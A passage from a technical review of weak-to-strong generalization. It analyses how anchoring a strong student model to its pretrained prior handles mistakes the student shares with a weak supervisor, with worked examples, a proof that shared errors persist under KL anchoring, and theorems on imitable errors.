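# Shared errors between weak supervisors and a strong model's pretrained prior

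## Weak supervision, the pretrained prior and anchoring

A large language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Its developers then fine-tune it by training it for a much shorter time on examples of the task they care about, each labeled with an answer. The labels usually come from people who can do the task. Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when the labels come from a source less capable than the model, but the model still ends up more accurate than its labels.

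Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) set out the standard experiment in the OpenAI study *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They split a dataset with known answers in half and fine-tuned a small pretrained model, the weak supervisor, on the true labels for the first half. The supervisor then predicted answers for the second half, and those predictions, mistakes included, are the weak labels. Next they fine-tuned a much larger pretrained model, the strong student, on the weak labels alone. They also fine-tuned the same large model on true labels. Its accuracy, called the strong ceiling, is an estimate of the best the large model can do on the task. The models belonged to the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. The tasks were 22 yes-or-no language benchmarks, chess puzzles, and reward modelling (predicting which of several chatbot replies a person will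 prefer).

The usual score is the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The same study included a small image experiment in which AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, served as the supervisor. AlexNet labelled 56.6% of test images correctly. A student built on a stronger vision model reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on true labels. The student therefore gained 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points, a performance gap recovered (PGR) of about 0.42. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means the weak labels worked as well as true ones.

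PGR is unreliable when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is small. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a run in which the student beat its supervisor by 2.75 points, but the ceiling was only about a quarter of a point above the supervisor, so the PGR was roughly 1,000%.

Without any remedy, a student from the top of the GPT-4 family trained by a GPT-2-level supervisor recovered about half of the performance gap on the language benchmarks, but closer to 10% on reward modelling. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic project by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, uses the same set-up. The researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods on chat preferences and got a best performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23, while a team of AI agents that searched for methods on its own reached 0.97. The agents could submit predictions for scoring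 as often as they liked, so their score probably overstates how well their methods work.

The small model stands in for a human supervisor. Developers now steer chatbots largely by having people rate their outputs, which works as long as the raters can tell good from bad. Burns and colleagues give the example of an assistant that produces a million lines of complicated code. Reviewers could not reliably tell whether the code follows instructions or is safe to run. Researchers cannot yet run a controlled trial of people supervising systems far more capable than themselves, but they can have a small model supervise a large one and check the result against known answers.

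Burns and colleagues name two places where the analogy fails. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, so they may copy human mistakes more readily than a large model copies a small one's. And the pretraining text already contains people doing many of these tasks, which may make the ability easier to bring out than a superhuman one would be. They also note in a footnote that all the models in the family share one pretraining dataset, so the supervisor and student learned from the same text. This overlap matters more for shared errors than the two differences. A human supervisor would also share this connection with the student, since people wrote most of that text.

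### The pretrained prior

The usual explanation for why a strong model can outperform the weak labels it is trained on is that it can already do the task, more or less, and the labels only have to indicate which task it is. The pretrained prior is the set of answers the strong model would give before seeing any weak labels.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested how much weak-to-strong generalization depends on pretraining. They used hundreds of intermediate snapshots from the pretraining of two open model families, Pythia and OLMo, as students. Students from early snapshots failed to surpass their supervisors, while students from later ones succeeded. The change was abrupt enough for Yao and colleagues to call it a phase transition. In their mathematical model, a student without pretraining learns nothing useful even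 from true labels, while a pretrained student improves at first and then stalls at a level set by the supervisor's bias.

Nobody can look the prior up. Researchers have to elicit it, and there are several ways to do so.

A zero-shot prompt gives the model a question without any solved examples. For science questions, Burns and colleagues showed the model a question and a candidate answer and told it to respond with 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if not. A few-shot prompt puts solved examples before the question, and they used five. A linear probe predicts the label from the model's internal activations rather than from its answer to a prompt. The researcher freezes the model, records its activations on each item, and fits a simple classifier (a logistic regression) to them.

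These readings can differ widely. On seven language tasks, zero-shot and five-shot accuracy was poor at most model sizes but rose steeply for the largest models, where five-shot prompting matched fine-tuning on many tasks. In a related comparison, linear probes trained on true labels averaged 72%, while full fine-tuning on the same labels averaged 82%, so less of the answer was linearly readable from the activations than the model could produce after training.

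Of these readings, only the zero-shot prompt uses no labels at all. If a probe is fitted to the weak labels, or a few-shot prompt includes examples with weak labels, part of the supervisor's error pattern leaks into a reading that is meant to reflect the student's own prior. One method that Wen and colleagues' agents found fits a probe without labels, by looking for a direction in the activations along which a statement and its opposite get opposite scores. The probe can't determine which end of the direction means "true", so the method chooses the end that agrees with the majority of the weak labels.

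The measured prior also depends on the wording of the prompt. Another of the agents' methods measures the base model's preference with three prompt templates and both orders of the two replies, then uses the spread of the six results to judge how far to trust their average. When Wen and colleagues moved this method to production data and a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.0, the gain was half a point, within noise. The base model's preferences, which they read from a single forced choice between A and B, were too weak to correct any labels. They suspect that they elicited the prior badly and that richer prompts might have brought out more of it. If so, the prior can appear wrong on a question when elicited one way and right when elicited another, so any count of its mistakes depends on how it was elicited.

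### Anchoring

Training on weak labels can destroy some of what the prior had right. In the chess experiments of Burns and colleagues, some strong students with very weak supervisors ended up less accurate than the same model was zero-shot. In reward modelling, when the gap between the two models was large, the student's true accuracy often rose early in training and began to fall well before the end of the first pass through the data. The student first learned the task and then the supervisor's errors. On the language benchmarks, stopping at the best point would have added 15 percentage points of PGR over training to the end, but finding that point requires true labels, which are assumed to be unavailable in this setting.

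Anchoring here means any training method that penalises or limits the student's departure from its pretrained prior. The most direct version keeps a frozen copy of the original model and adds a penalty when the student's output probabilities drift from the copy's. The penalty is usually a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a number that is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as the second gives less probability to outcomes that are likely under the first. If the original model put 90% on "yes" and the student has moved to 60%, the divergence is 0.23; at 10% it is 1.76. *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) describes using this method on a model with 744 billion parameters, with a weight of 0.1 on the KL term. The training examples there were carefully selected and there was no weak supervisor, so the anchor guarded against general damage to the model. KL divergence has another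 role in weak-to-strong work. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) lists "reverse KL" losses, which change how the student fits the labels so that it tolerates noisy ones better.

A second approach works on the weights, the numbers that make up the model. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) proposed fine-tuning as normal, then averaging each original weight with its tuned value, using a mixing coefficient between 0 (all original) and 1 (all tuned). The averaged model kept its accuracy on the data used for tuning and did better than the tuned model on other kinds of data. Other methods penalise distance from the original weights during training.

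The third approach uses no frozen copy. Burns and colleagues added a confidence loss, a term that rewards the student for confident predictions even when they contradict the weak labels. This term reinforces the student's current answer, so it anchors the student to the prior only to the extent that the student has not yet moved away from it.

Le and colleagues compared several of these methods in reward modelling. Their own method penalises drift in the hidden states, the internal activations from which the model computes its output. A 1-billion-parameter model supervised an 8-billion-parameter student on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences between replies. They tested the student on HelpSteer3 and on two datasets it had not trained on. The figures are the student's accuracy minus the supervisor's, in percentage points.

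| Training method | HelpSteer3 (same data) | Anthropic Helpful (new data) | UltraFeedback (new data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak labels only | 1.71 | 1.46 | 4.80 |
| Averaging with original weights | 1.38 | 4.12 | 5.32 |
| Penalty on distance between weights | 2.69 | 4.16 | 9.03 |
| Penalty on drift in hidden states | 3.57 | 8.19 | 7.93 |

All the anchors helped on new data. Weight averaging slightly reduced performance on the data used for training, which may be why Burns and colleagues, who mostly tested on the same kind of data, saw no benefit from related methods (a running average of weights during training, stronger weight decay, and updates limited to a few dimensions). They also say that they did not fully tune these methods. Le and colleagues tried three strengths for the hidden-state penalty, spread over a hundredfold range, and the weakest did best on every measure. In one pairing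 with a different model family, the student stayed 2.61 points below its supervisor on new data, whatever the strength of the anchor and whichever layer it was applied to.

### The prior as a second witness

An anchored student learns from both the weak label and the prior, and the method treats the prior as further evidence about the true label. One of the agents' methods in Wen and colleagues' project does this explicitly. It estimates the supervisor's error rate on each kind of item, then uses Bayes' rule to combine the weak label with the base model's zero-shot preference, so the result relies mainly on the prior where the supervisor seems unreliable. This method reached a PGR of 0.78 on chat preferences.

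When the weak label is wrong and the prior is right, the error is correctable, because anchoring the student to the prior pulls it towards the truth. When both give the same wrong answer, a shared error, the label pushes the student towards the mistake and the anchor holds it there. Under Bayes' rule, the student then assigns the wrong answer a higher probability than the prior did, because the label agrees with the prior.

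In a hypothetical but plausible case, a physics quiz asks whether air speeds up over the top of an aeroplane wing because it has farther to travel and must meet the air from underneath at the rear edge. This is false, because the two streams need not meet, and the upper one in fact arrives first. But popular books and classroom handouts have repeated the explanation for decades, and a model of 1 billion parameters and one of 8 billion, both pretrained on the same web pages, could easily both mark it correct. Suppose the small model assigns 80% to "correct" and the large one 85%. A KL penalty holds the student near 85%, and a confidence loss pushes it towards 100%. Averaging the weights blends two versions of the large model that both favour "correct". If the student's pretraining data had included enough rebuttals, it might have got the question right, and the same weak label would then be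 a correctable error. The label alone therefore doesn't show whether the error is shared or correctable.

The small model may answer a question about a long story wrongly because it has lost track of who is speaking. That mistake comes from limited capacity, and the large model has no particular reason to repeat it.

PGR can fail to detect shared errors. If the large model marks the wing explanation correct even after fine-tuning on true labels, the item counts as wrong for the supervisor, the student and the ceiling, so it cancels out of both differences in the formula. A student can therefore reach a PGR of 1 and still make all of these errors.

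Reweighting the pretrained prior and the weak labels also does not remove an error they share. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) analyses estimators that balance a source model against weak labels through a single coefficient. It concludes that because both are biased, no mixture of them will in general converge on the truth as the data grow. Different biases may offset each other on some items, but when the two biases are identical, every mixture has that same bias.

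*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* accordingly argues that anyone who wants to improve weak supervision should find out whether the strong model already has the right answer. For anchoring, the questions are when the mistakes of the supervisor and the prior overlap so much that anchoring has nothing left to correct, and how to measure that overlap. Raw agreement is a poor measure because two accurate models will agree on most items anyway. Scores such as error consistency and CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement) were designed to correct for this.

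## Which mistakes anchoring can correct

The overlap between the weak supervisor's mistakes and those of the strong student's pretrained prior matters, as a calculation with made-up accuracies shows. Suppose the supervisor gets 70% of a set of yes-or-no questions right and the prior gets 80% right. Each question falls into one of four groups: both are right, only the supervisor is wrong, only the prior is wrong, or both are wrong. Because each question has only one wrong answer, both make the same error whenever both are wrong.

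The sizes of these groups depend on how much the mistakes overlap, as well as on the accuracies. The supervisor is wrong on 0.30 of the questions and the prior on 0.20, so both could be wrong on anywhere from 0 to 0.20 of them. If the mistakes are independent, both are wrong on 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06 of the questions. If the prior's errors are nested inside the supervisor's, meaning the supervisor misses every question the prior misses, both are wrong on 0.20. The table gives these two cases, the midpoint between them, and a case with the accuracies swapped.

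| | Independent | Halfway | Nested | Accuracies swapped, nested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Only the supervisor wrong | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Only the prior wrong | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Both wrong | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Share of the supervisor's mistakes that the prior could correct | 80% | 57% | 33% | 0% |
| Accuracy of a perfect referee choosing between the two | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
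| Accuracy of following the prior throughout | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

The perfect referee picks the right answer whenever either source has it, so no rule that picks between the two sources can be more accurate. As their errors overlap more, the referee's accuracy falls from 0.94 to 0.80.

A student that always follows the prior is 0.10 more accurate than the supervisor in each of the first three columns, however much their errors overlap. It gains the questions that only the supervisor misses and loses the ones that only the prior misses. If b is the share that both miss, the net gain is (0.30 − b) − (0.20 − b), and b cancels. A more accurate prior therefore still helps when the overlap is large, but the overlap limits the extra gain from choosing well between the prior and the weak labels. That extra gain is 0.14 with independent errors, 0.07 at the midpoint and zero when the errors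 are nested. In the nested column, anchoring works but the weak labels add nothing, so the best policy is to ignore them.

### Finding the correctable errors

No real method can perfectly judge between the supervisor's answer and the prior's. A rule that sees only these two answers has a choice to make only where they disagree, which is on 38% of questions in the independent case, 24% at the midpoint and 10% in the nested case. Always choosing the prior's answer is right on 63%, 71% and 100% of those disagreements, respectively. A selective rule is useful only if it beats these rates, so as the errors overlap more, it has to be more accurate and has fewer questions on which it can help.

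Agreement also becomes weaker evidence that a label is correct. Of the questions on which the supervisor and the prior agree, both are wrong on 10% in the independent case and 22% in the nested case. This matters for methods that keep a weak label only if a second model confirms it. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) tested such a filter on multiple-choice questions, keeping only the labels on which two weak supervisors agreed. With a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 student, the filter recovered 67% of the improvement from true labels, compared with 48% for randomly chosen weak labels. With three Qwen3 students (4, 8 and 14 billion parameters), it did worse than random choice. Mistakes that both supervisors make pass the filter and could explain the worse results, but the filter also favours easy questions, which could explain them equally well.

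Their own method recovered 99% for the same OLMo 2 student. They used questions with known answers from a different benchmark to train a small network to predict, from the supervisor's internal activations, whether a weak label is correct. On the multiple-choice questions, 98% of the labels the network ranked highest were correct. Training on true labels for other questions gives the network information that neither the supervisor's answer nor the prior's contains, so it can reject a weak label even when both are wrong. But rejecting the label does not supply the right answer, and an anchor would still hold the student to the prior's wrong one.

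The supervisor's own confidence is an easier signal to obtain. Burns and colleagues tried training only on the 5% to 20% of examples in each class where the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the weak labels were only around 60% accurate and stopped helping once accuracy reached 70% to 80%.

### When anchoring is useless

The last column of the table swaps the accuracies, so the supervisor gets 80% right and the prior 70%. Every mistake of the supervisor is also a mistake of the prior, so none can be corrected. On a tenth of the questions the supervisor is right and the prior is wrong, and moving the labels towards the prior can only make some of these wrong. The referee's best accuracy is therefore 0.80, reached by leaving the labels unchanged. This case is plausible, since most of the models that Burns and colleagues tested did poorly zero-shot, while the supervisors had been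 fine-tuned on true labels.

Let C be the share of questions that only the supervisor gets wrong and H the share that only the prior gets wrong. An anchor that corrects a fraction s of the first group and introduces errors on a fraction t of the second changes accuracy by sC − tH. With s = 0.8 and t = 0.3, the gain is 0.15 in the independent case, 0.12 at the midpoint and 0.08 in the nested case. In the nested case, this fairly selective anchor does worse than following the prior on every question, because the supervisor is never right where the prior is wrong.

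If C is zero, the anchor can only do harm, whatever its method or strength. If C is above zero, the anchor helps only when sC is greater than tH. An anchor that treats all disagreements alike has s equal to t, so it helps only if the prior is more accurate than the supervisor. A less accurate prior can still help if the anchor is selective enough. With the swapped accuracies and independent errors, C is 0.14 and H is 0.24, so s must be more than about 1.7 times t for the anchor to help.

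When a method averages two sets of probabilities with equal weight, the more confident side decides each yes-or-no disagreement. The anchor then corrects more answers than it spoils if the prior tends to be more confident where it is right, even if nobody designed the method to be selective. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* reports a pattern of this kind for image classifiers. On unfamiliar kinds of images, the original model had the larger margin between its top two scores, and on most of the test sets it overrode the fine-tuned classifier more often than it was overridden. On the familiar data, the fine-tuned classifier had the larger margin. Weak supervisors and language-model priors may or may not follow the same pattern, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues warn that confidence on complex tasks often favours mistakes.

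### Why a stronger penalty doesn't correct a shared error

Algebraically, a heavier anchoring penalty cannot correct a shared error that a lighter one leaves in place, at least when the student can set its probabilities on each question separately.

Write w for the weak label's probabilities over the possible answers, p for the prior's and q for the student's. The KL divergence is

KL(a‖b) = Σ a(y) log [a(y) / b(y)],

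where the sum runs over the answers y. Training minimises a term for fitting the label plus λ times a term for staying near the prior, and λ sets the strength of the anchor. KL divergence is not symmetric, so the order inside the brackets matters.

Suppose the student comes second in both terms, as it does when training uses the ordinary cross-entropy loss and the anchor penalises KL(p‖q). The objective is KL(w‖q) + λ KL(p‖q). Only −Σ [w(y) + λp(y)] log q(y) depends on the student, and that is a cross-entropy against a single combined target. Cross-entropy is smallest when the student matches the target, so the optimum is a weighted average:

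q = (w + λp) / (1 + λ).

If the student q is the first argument of both KL terms, the objective is KL(q‖w) + λ KL(q‖p). Collecting the logarithms gives (1 + λ) Σ q(y) log [q(y) / g(y)], where g(y) = w(y)^(1/(1+λ)) × p(y)^(λ/(1+λ)) is a weighted geometric mean of w and p. The objective is smallest when q is g rescaled to sum to 1.

Both results are classical in the study of how to pool several people's probability estimates, and *Geometric and Arithmetic Likelihood Aggregation for Diffusions with Heterogeneous Volatility* (2026) states them for any number of distributions and any positive weights. *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses "forward" KL for the version that gives the ordinary average, while *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses it for the version that gives the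 geometric mean, so it's safer to check the order of the arguments than to trust the label.

The geometric mean and the ordinary average can differ a good deal. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives the example of one forecaster at 0.1% and another at 50%, where the geometric mean is about 3% and the ordinary average is 25%. A very confident source therefore influences the geometric mean more.

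Neither the ordinary average nor the geometric mean of the weak label and the prior corrects an error they share. Suppose the weak label w and the prior p both rank a wrong answer a first, so that w(a) > w(b) and p(a) > p(b) for every other answer b. Then w(a) + λp(a) > w(b) + λp(b) for every λ ≥ 0, so the ordinary average ranks a first. The geometric mean does too, because it raises the probabilities to nonnegative powers and multiplies them, which preserves the order. The student therefore ranks a first at every anchoring strength, from λ = 0, where it copies the weak label, to the limit of large λ, where it approaches the prior.

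Some methods combine the ordinary cross-entropy fit with an anchor that puts the student first, KL(q‖p). This optimum has no equally simple formula, but an exchange argument shows that it ranks a first. Suppose the best q gave some other answer b more probability than a. Swapping the two probabilities would improve both the fit and the anchor term, because the weak labels and the prior each give a more probability than b, so q could not have been optimal. A tie is not optimal either, because moving a little probability from b to a lowers the total loss.

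The same is true of training against a reward. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) shows that when a method maximises a reward r minus α times KL(q‖p), the solution is proportional to p(y) × exp(r(y)/α). If the reward comes from a weak supervisor that scores the wrong answer highest, and the prior also favours that answer, the solution favours it too.

In the aeroplane-wing example, the supervisor put 80% on the false explanation and the prior put 85% on it, so the student's probability stays between those two figures for every λ, under both the ordinary average and the geometric mean. If the prior had put only 15% on the false explanation, the student would have switched to the right answer once λ passed 0.86 under the ordinary average or 0.80 under the geometric mean.

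Burns and colleagues also tried a loss that entrenches shared errors as Bayes' rule does. Its target is proportional to the product of the weak label's probabilities and the student's current ones. While the student is still at its prior, that target gives 96% probability to the false explanation. The loss beat plain fine-tuning on two language tasks in early tests but did much worse than their main confidence loss. Replacing the product with a geometric mean did not help.

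Moving the anchor during training doesn't help either. *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) describes a method that builds each training target as a weighted average of the student's current distribution and a fine-tuned one. If both distributions rank the same wrong answer first, the target does too, and the next round starts from a student trained toward that target.

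The proof applies only when the supervisor and the prior favor the same wrong answer. With more than two options, they can favor different wrong answers. Suppose the truth is C, the supervisor gives A, B and C probabilities of 50%, 10% and 40%, and the prior gives them 10%, 50% and 40%. Choosing either source's answer would be wrong, but the ordinary average of their probabilities is 30%, 30% and 40%, so the blended student correctly answers C. On multiple-choice tests, the share of questions that both sources get wrong therefore overstates the share that anchoring can't correct.

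### What the proof leaves out

In the proof, a student trained with λ set to 0 copies every weak label exactly and recovers none of the performance gap. Burns and colleagues' students beat their supervisors without any anchor, so the assumption that each question has its own free probabilities must be wrong for real models. A student uses one set of parameters for all questions, so fitting a few hundred correctly labelled questions about airflow may also correct its answer to the wing question, even though that question's own label is wrong. In this case the anchor would hinder the correction, because it penalises the student for moving away from the prior's mistake.

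Without an anchor, the direction of the KL can also matter only because the student's parameters are shared across questions. On any single question, KL(w‖q) and KL(q‖w) are both smallest when the student equals the label. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* that putting the student first, as in KL(q‖w), gave better students in most settings. They also proved that a sufficiently pretrained student trained this way on its last layer alone beats its supervisor by the size of their disagreement. A student free to match every label would end up with no disagreement, and so no gain.

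Burns and colleagues' confidence loss gets round the proof differently, by using a fact about the whole batch of questions. Its target mixes the weak label with the student's own answer rounded to 0 or 1. For the largest students, the student's answer has a weight of 0.75 after a warm-up period. The method sets the rounding cut-off so that half of each batch counts as "yes", rather than fixing it at 50%. If the student puts 85% on the wing explanation but more than 85% on most other items in the batch, its answer counts as a "no". With a weak label of 0.80, the target becomes 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20, and training pushes the student towards the truth.

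This works because the researchers balanced their datasets so that about half the correct answers were "yes", information that came from neither the supervisor nor the prior. It should help most when the prior is biased toward "yes" on all questions. It can just as easily push a correct answer toward the wrong one if that answer falls on the wrong side of the cut-off. Burns and colleagues report that the balancing made little difference for most pairs of models and datasets and significantly improved results for a few. They consider it practical only for tasks with few classes.

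Whether averaging weights can correct a shared mistake depends on which layers fine-tuning changed. If it changed only the final linear layer, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' raw scores, which amounts to the geometric mean, so the proof applies. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* likewise notes that if two models make the same mistake, so will their combination. If fine-tuning changed every layer, the averaged network's outputs need not lie between those of the two original models, so it could in principle answer correctly where both were wrong.

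The measured gains from averaging the original and fine-tuned models don't show that averaging corrects shared errors. Across five sets of unfamiliar images, the original model was 73.4% accurate, the fully fine-tuned one 68.6% and their equal average 76.9%. But averaging only the final layer, which cannot correct a shared error, also beat both models being averaged, with 75.9% against 73.4% and 72.6%. Averaging two models that err on different images is enough to produce such a gain. The fine-tuning also used true labels, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when the labels and the original model share mistakes.

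The proof doesn't cover the hidden-state penalty of Le and colleagues for another reason. The penalty limits how far the student's activations drift, but it doesn't hold the student to the pretrained model's preference between replies, because a new output layer could produce a different preference from the same activations. The student learns its preference from the weak supervisor's labels, so where these are wrong, the penalty helps only if the mistake is hard to express through the pretrained activations.

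### Shared errors and imitable errors

Whether a supervisor's mistake does lasting damage also depends on whether it is imitable, meaning that the student can learn to reproduce it from its own features. The four groups leave this out. A supervisor that marks long answers as correct makes an imitable mistake, because any language model can tell a long answer from a short one. A person who occasionally clicks the wrong button makes mistakes that follow no pattern, so the student can't learn to predict them. A mistake can be imitable without being shared, as when a large model's prior favors neither long nor short answers but training on the labels teaches the model to prefer long ones.

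Burns and colleagues looked for imitation by measuring how often the student and supervisor gave the same answer on test questions. Without the confidence loss, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so the students had picked up some of its mistakes. Larger students agreed with those mistakes less often than smaller ones did. The confidence loss also lowered agreement, mainly on questions where the supervisor was wrong.

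Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, make this idea exact for linear students trained with squared loss. Such a student learns only the part of the labels that its features can represent, so it inherits only that part of the supervisor's error. In one of their examples, the labels have an average squared error of 5 in both of two cases, but the student's squared error is 3 in the first and 6 in the second, because only in the second does the larger label error lie in a direction the student can represent. The theorems in the next section relate the error the student inherits to the features it shares with the supervisor.

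Adding an anchor to this model takes one more step of arithmetic. Suppose the student can represent both the truth and its own prior, and that it minimises its squared distance from the weak labels plus λ times its squared distance from the prior. The error that remains is

(imitable part of the supervisor's error + λ × prior's error) / (1 + λ).

Suppose the supervisor's error has size 1, and the prior is either correct or wrong by the same amount in the same direction. The table gives the student's remaining error in each case.

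| | The student can imitate the error | The student cannot imitate the error |
|---|---|---|
| Prior right | 1/(1 + λ): anchoring corrects the error, and a stronger anchor corrects more of it | 0: the student drops the error with or without an anchor |
| Prior wrong in the same way | 1: the student keeps the error at every strength | λ/(1 + λ): anchoring brings back a mistake that the student would have dropped |

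The wing question belongs at the lower left if the student's features make the false explanation easy to express. The bias towards long answers belongs at the upper left. A human labeller's slip belongs on the right, in the lower cell if the prior also misses that question. An unanchored student could learn the right answer to such a question from correct labels on nearby questions.

Two pairs of models could therefore have the same accuracies and the same number of shared errors but respond in opposite ways to an anchor. With λ = 1, the anchor halves the student's error at the upper left, but at the lower right it creates an error half as large as the supervisor's. A single anchor strength for the whole dataset has to compromise between these effects. If future models predict human answers as well as Burns and colleagues expect, more of the human supervisors' mistakes will fall in the left-hand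 column. Anchoring would then be more necessary for the mistakes that the prior doesn't make, but it still wouldn't correct mistakes the prior shares.

Placing a particular question in the table requires knowing the truth. Li and Cai show that adding any function to the truth and subtracting it from every supervisor's error leaves every supervisor's predictions unchanged. Unlabelled data can therefore reveal how the sources differ from one another, but not an error that they all make. In one of their constructions, two possible truths are consistent with exactly the same unlabelled data, but a student trained on a given supervisor's labels does better than that supervisor under one truth and worse under the other. In one of these two cases, any method without true labels must be wrong at least half the time about which truth holds.

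In the linear setting, a modest number of true labels can be enough to determine how much weight to give each source. The number needed grows with the number of sources, not with the size of the student's representation. If the prior counts as a second supervisor alongside the weak one, only one unknown has to be estimated. Estimating it is enough to set the strength of the anchor, but doesn't show which individual questions both sources got wrong.

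## Mathematical results on features shared by supervisor and student

Several theorems give exact conditions under which a student becomes more accurate than the weak supervisor that labeled its training data. They represent the student by its features, the numbers it computes from an input before answering, and leave out what it would have answered before training. In most of them, the gain depends on which of the supervisor's mistakes the student's features can express, so they mainly concern imitable errors. Their relevance to anchoring depends on what they assume about the source of the supervisor's mistakes.

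### Mistakes the student cannot fit without extra error

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, consider a student that learns from labels with fixed mistakes. The supervisor always gives the same input the same label, so there is no random noise for the student to average out. Their example is a rule that marks a film review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", marks it negative if "horrible" appears more often, and leaves all other reviews unlabelled.

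The proof relies on neighbouring inputs, which for text are paraphrases of each other. A student is robust at a review if it gives every paraphrase of that review the same answer. Among the truly negative reviews that the rule labels, let α be the share it labels wrongly. Suppose the student is right and robust on one of the correctly labelled reviews, and a paraphrase of it contains "incredible" and so has the wrong label. The student must then mark the paraphrase negative too, against its label. To copy the wrong label, it would have to answer the two differently or get both wrong, and if it got both wrong it would fail to match the correct label on the original review.

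The expansion condition requires enough of these links. Let U be the set of correctly labelled reviews on which some possible student is both robust and right. For constants c and q, every such U that holds more than a fraction q of the correctly labelled reviews must satisfy

(share of wrongly labelled reviews with a neighbour in U) > c × (share of correctly labelled reviews in U).

If c is 0.8, a robust student that is right on 90% of the correctly labelled reviews is also right on more than 72% of the wrongly labelled ones. The expansion condition applies only to sets that the student's class of functions can produce, so it depends on the student as well as the data. Robustness also depends on both. For example, a student that only counts words can reproduce the rule perfectly by putting all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible", but replacing one of those words with a synonym is enough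 to change its answer.

Write e for the share of labels that the trained student contradicts, and r for the share of reviews at which it is not robust. If α is below one half, and q, e and r are small enough, the student's true error is at most

e + α(1 − 1.5c) + 2αr / (1 − 2α).

Without expansion, the student's error is only guaranteed to be at most e + α, because the student might copy every wrong label and contradict only right ones. With α = 0.2, c = 0.8, e = 0.15 and a fully robust student, the theorem's bound is 0.11, compared with 0.35 without expansion. Setting e to zero in the same example gives a bound of −0.04, which is impossible for an error rate. A fully robust student must therefore contradict at least 4% of the labels, so it cannot fit all of the supervisor's mistakes.

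Lang and colleagues also show how to estimate c from a finite sample. Such a sample will rarely contain two reviews that paraphrase each other, so they generate the neighbours. A paraphrasing model rewrites a wrongly labelled review, and GPT-4 then adds the word that gives the rewrite the correct label. The share of wrongly labelled reviews whose generated neighbour falls in U is a lower bound on the left-hand side of the condition. They prove that a sample that is large compared with the complexity of the student's function class is unlikely to overstate the ratio by much. Finding the set with the smallest ratio is computationally intractable, so they train the student on many random samples, compute the ratio each time and keep the smallest. This search can miss the set with the smallest ratio, which would make the estimated c too high.

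They ran the check on IMDb film reviews, with a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained sentence model. Among the negative reviews that the rule labelled, it was wrong on 11%, the estimated c was 0.85 and the bound was 5%. The student's error was 4% in the worst of five runs. Among the positive reviews, the rule was wrong on 33%, c was 0.50 and the bound was 37%. The student's error was 35%, no better than the rule's. The bound separated the class where the student improved on the rule from the class where it did not, but two classes from a single dataset are a limited test. The check also needs true labels to separate the correctly labelled reviews from the wrongly labelled ones.

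This theorem covers systematic mistakes only if they have correctly labelled neighbours. If a supervisor accepts the false explanation of the aeroplane wing, it will probably accept every paraphrase of it, leaving the student no correctly labelled neighbour to generalise from. If 40% of the wrong labels are in clusters like this, c can be at most about 0.6.

### The misfit bound

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, reach a similar conclusion with a geometric argument. They study regression with squared error. The student keeps its pretrained features fixed and learns only a final function on top of them. That function comes from a convex set, one that contains every weighted average of its members, such as the set of linear functions.

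Treat each predictor as a point in space, with the squared distance between two points equal to the average squared difference between their predictions. Training on weak labels, with enough data, picks the point in the student's set that lies nearest to the supervisor. If the truth also lies in that set, the lines from the student to the supervisor and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. Pythagoras' theorem then gives

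student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit,

where the misfit is the average squared difference between the trained student and the weak labels. For linear functions the two sides are equal. If the supervisor's error is 5 and the student can't get closer to the labels than 2, the student's error is 3. Yao, Yang and colleagues' result on the direction of the KL divergence has the same form.

A developer can measure the misfit without true labels, which makes it attractive as a predictor, but its use depends on the assumption that the student can express the truth. Suppose the truth is the sum of two components, A and B, and the student has no feature for B. If the supervisor gets both components right, the student learns only A. The misfit is then the size of B, and the student is worse than its supervisor by the same amount. If the supervisor lacks B as well, both predict A, the misfit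 is zero and both are wrong by B. The misfit would also be zero if the supervisor were exactly right and the student could express the truth, or if the supervisor made a mistake that the student could copy in full.

When the truth lies only slightly outside the student's set, the guarantee survives with an extra term that grows with the distance between them.

### Noise inside and outside the shared features

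Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) ask in *Discrepancies are Virtue* why a student gains when both models are capable of the task. They treat fine-tuning as fitting a linear function on fixed features, which is a reasonable approximation when fine-tuning changes the weights only a little. In practice, a fine-tuned model relies mostly on a few directions in its feature space. The number of these directions is the model's intrinsic dimension, written d_s for the student and d_w for the supervisor.

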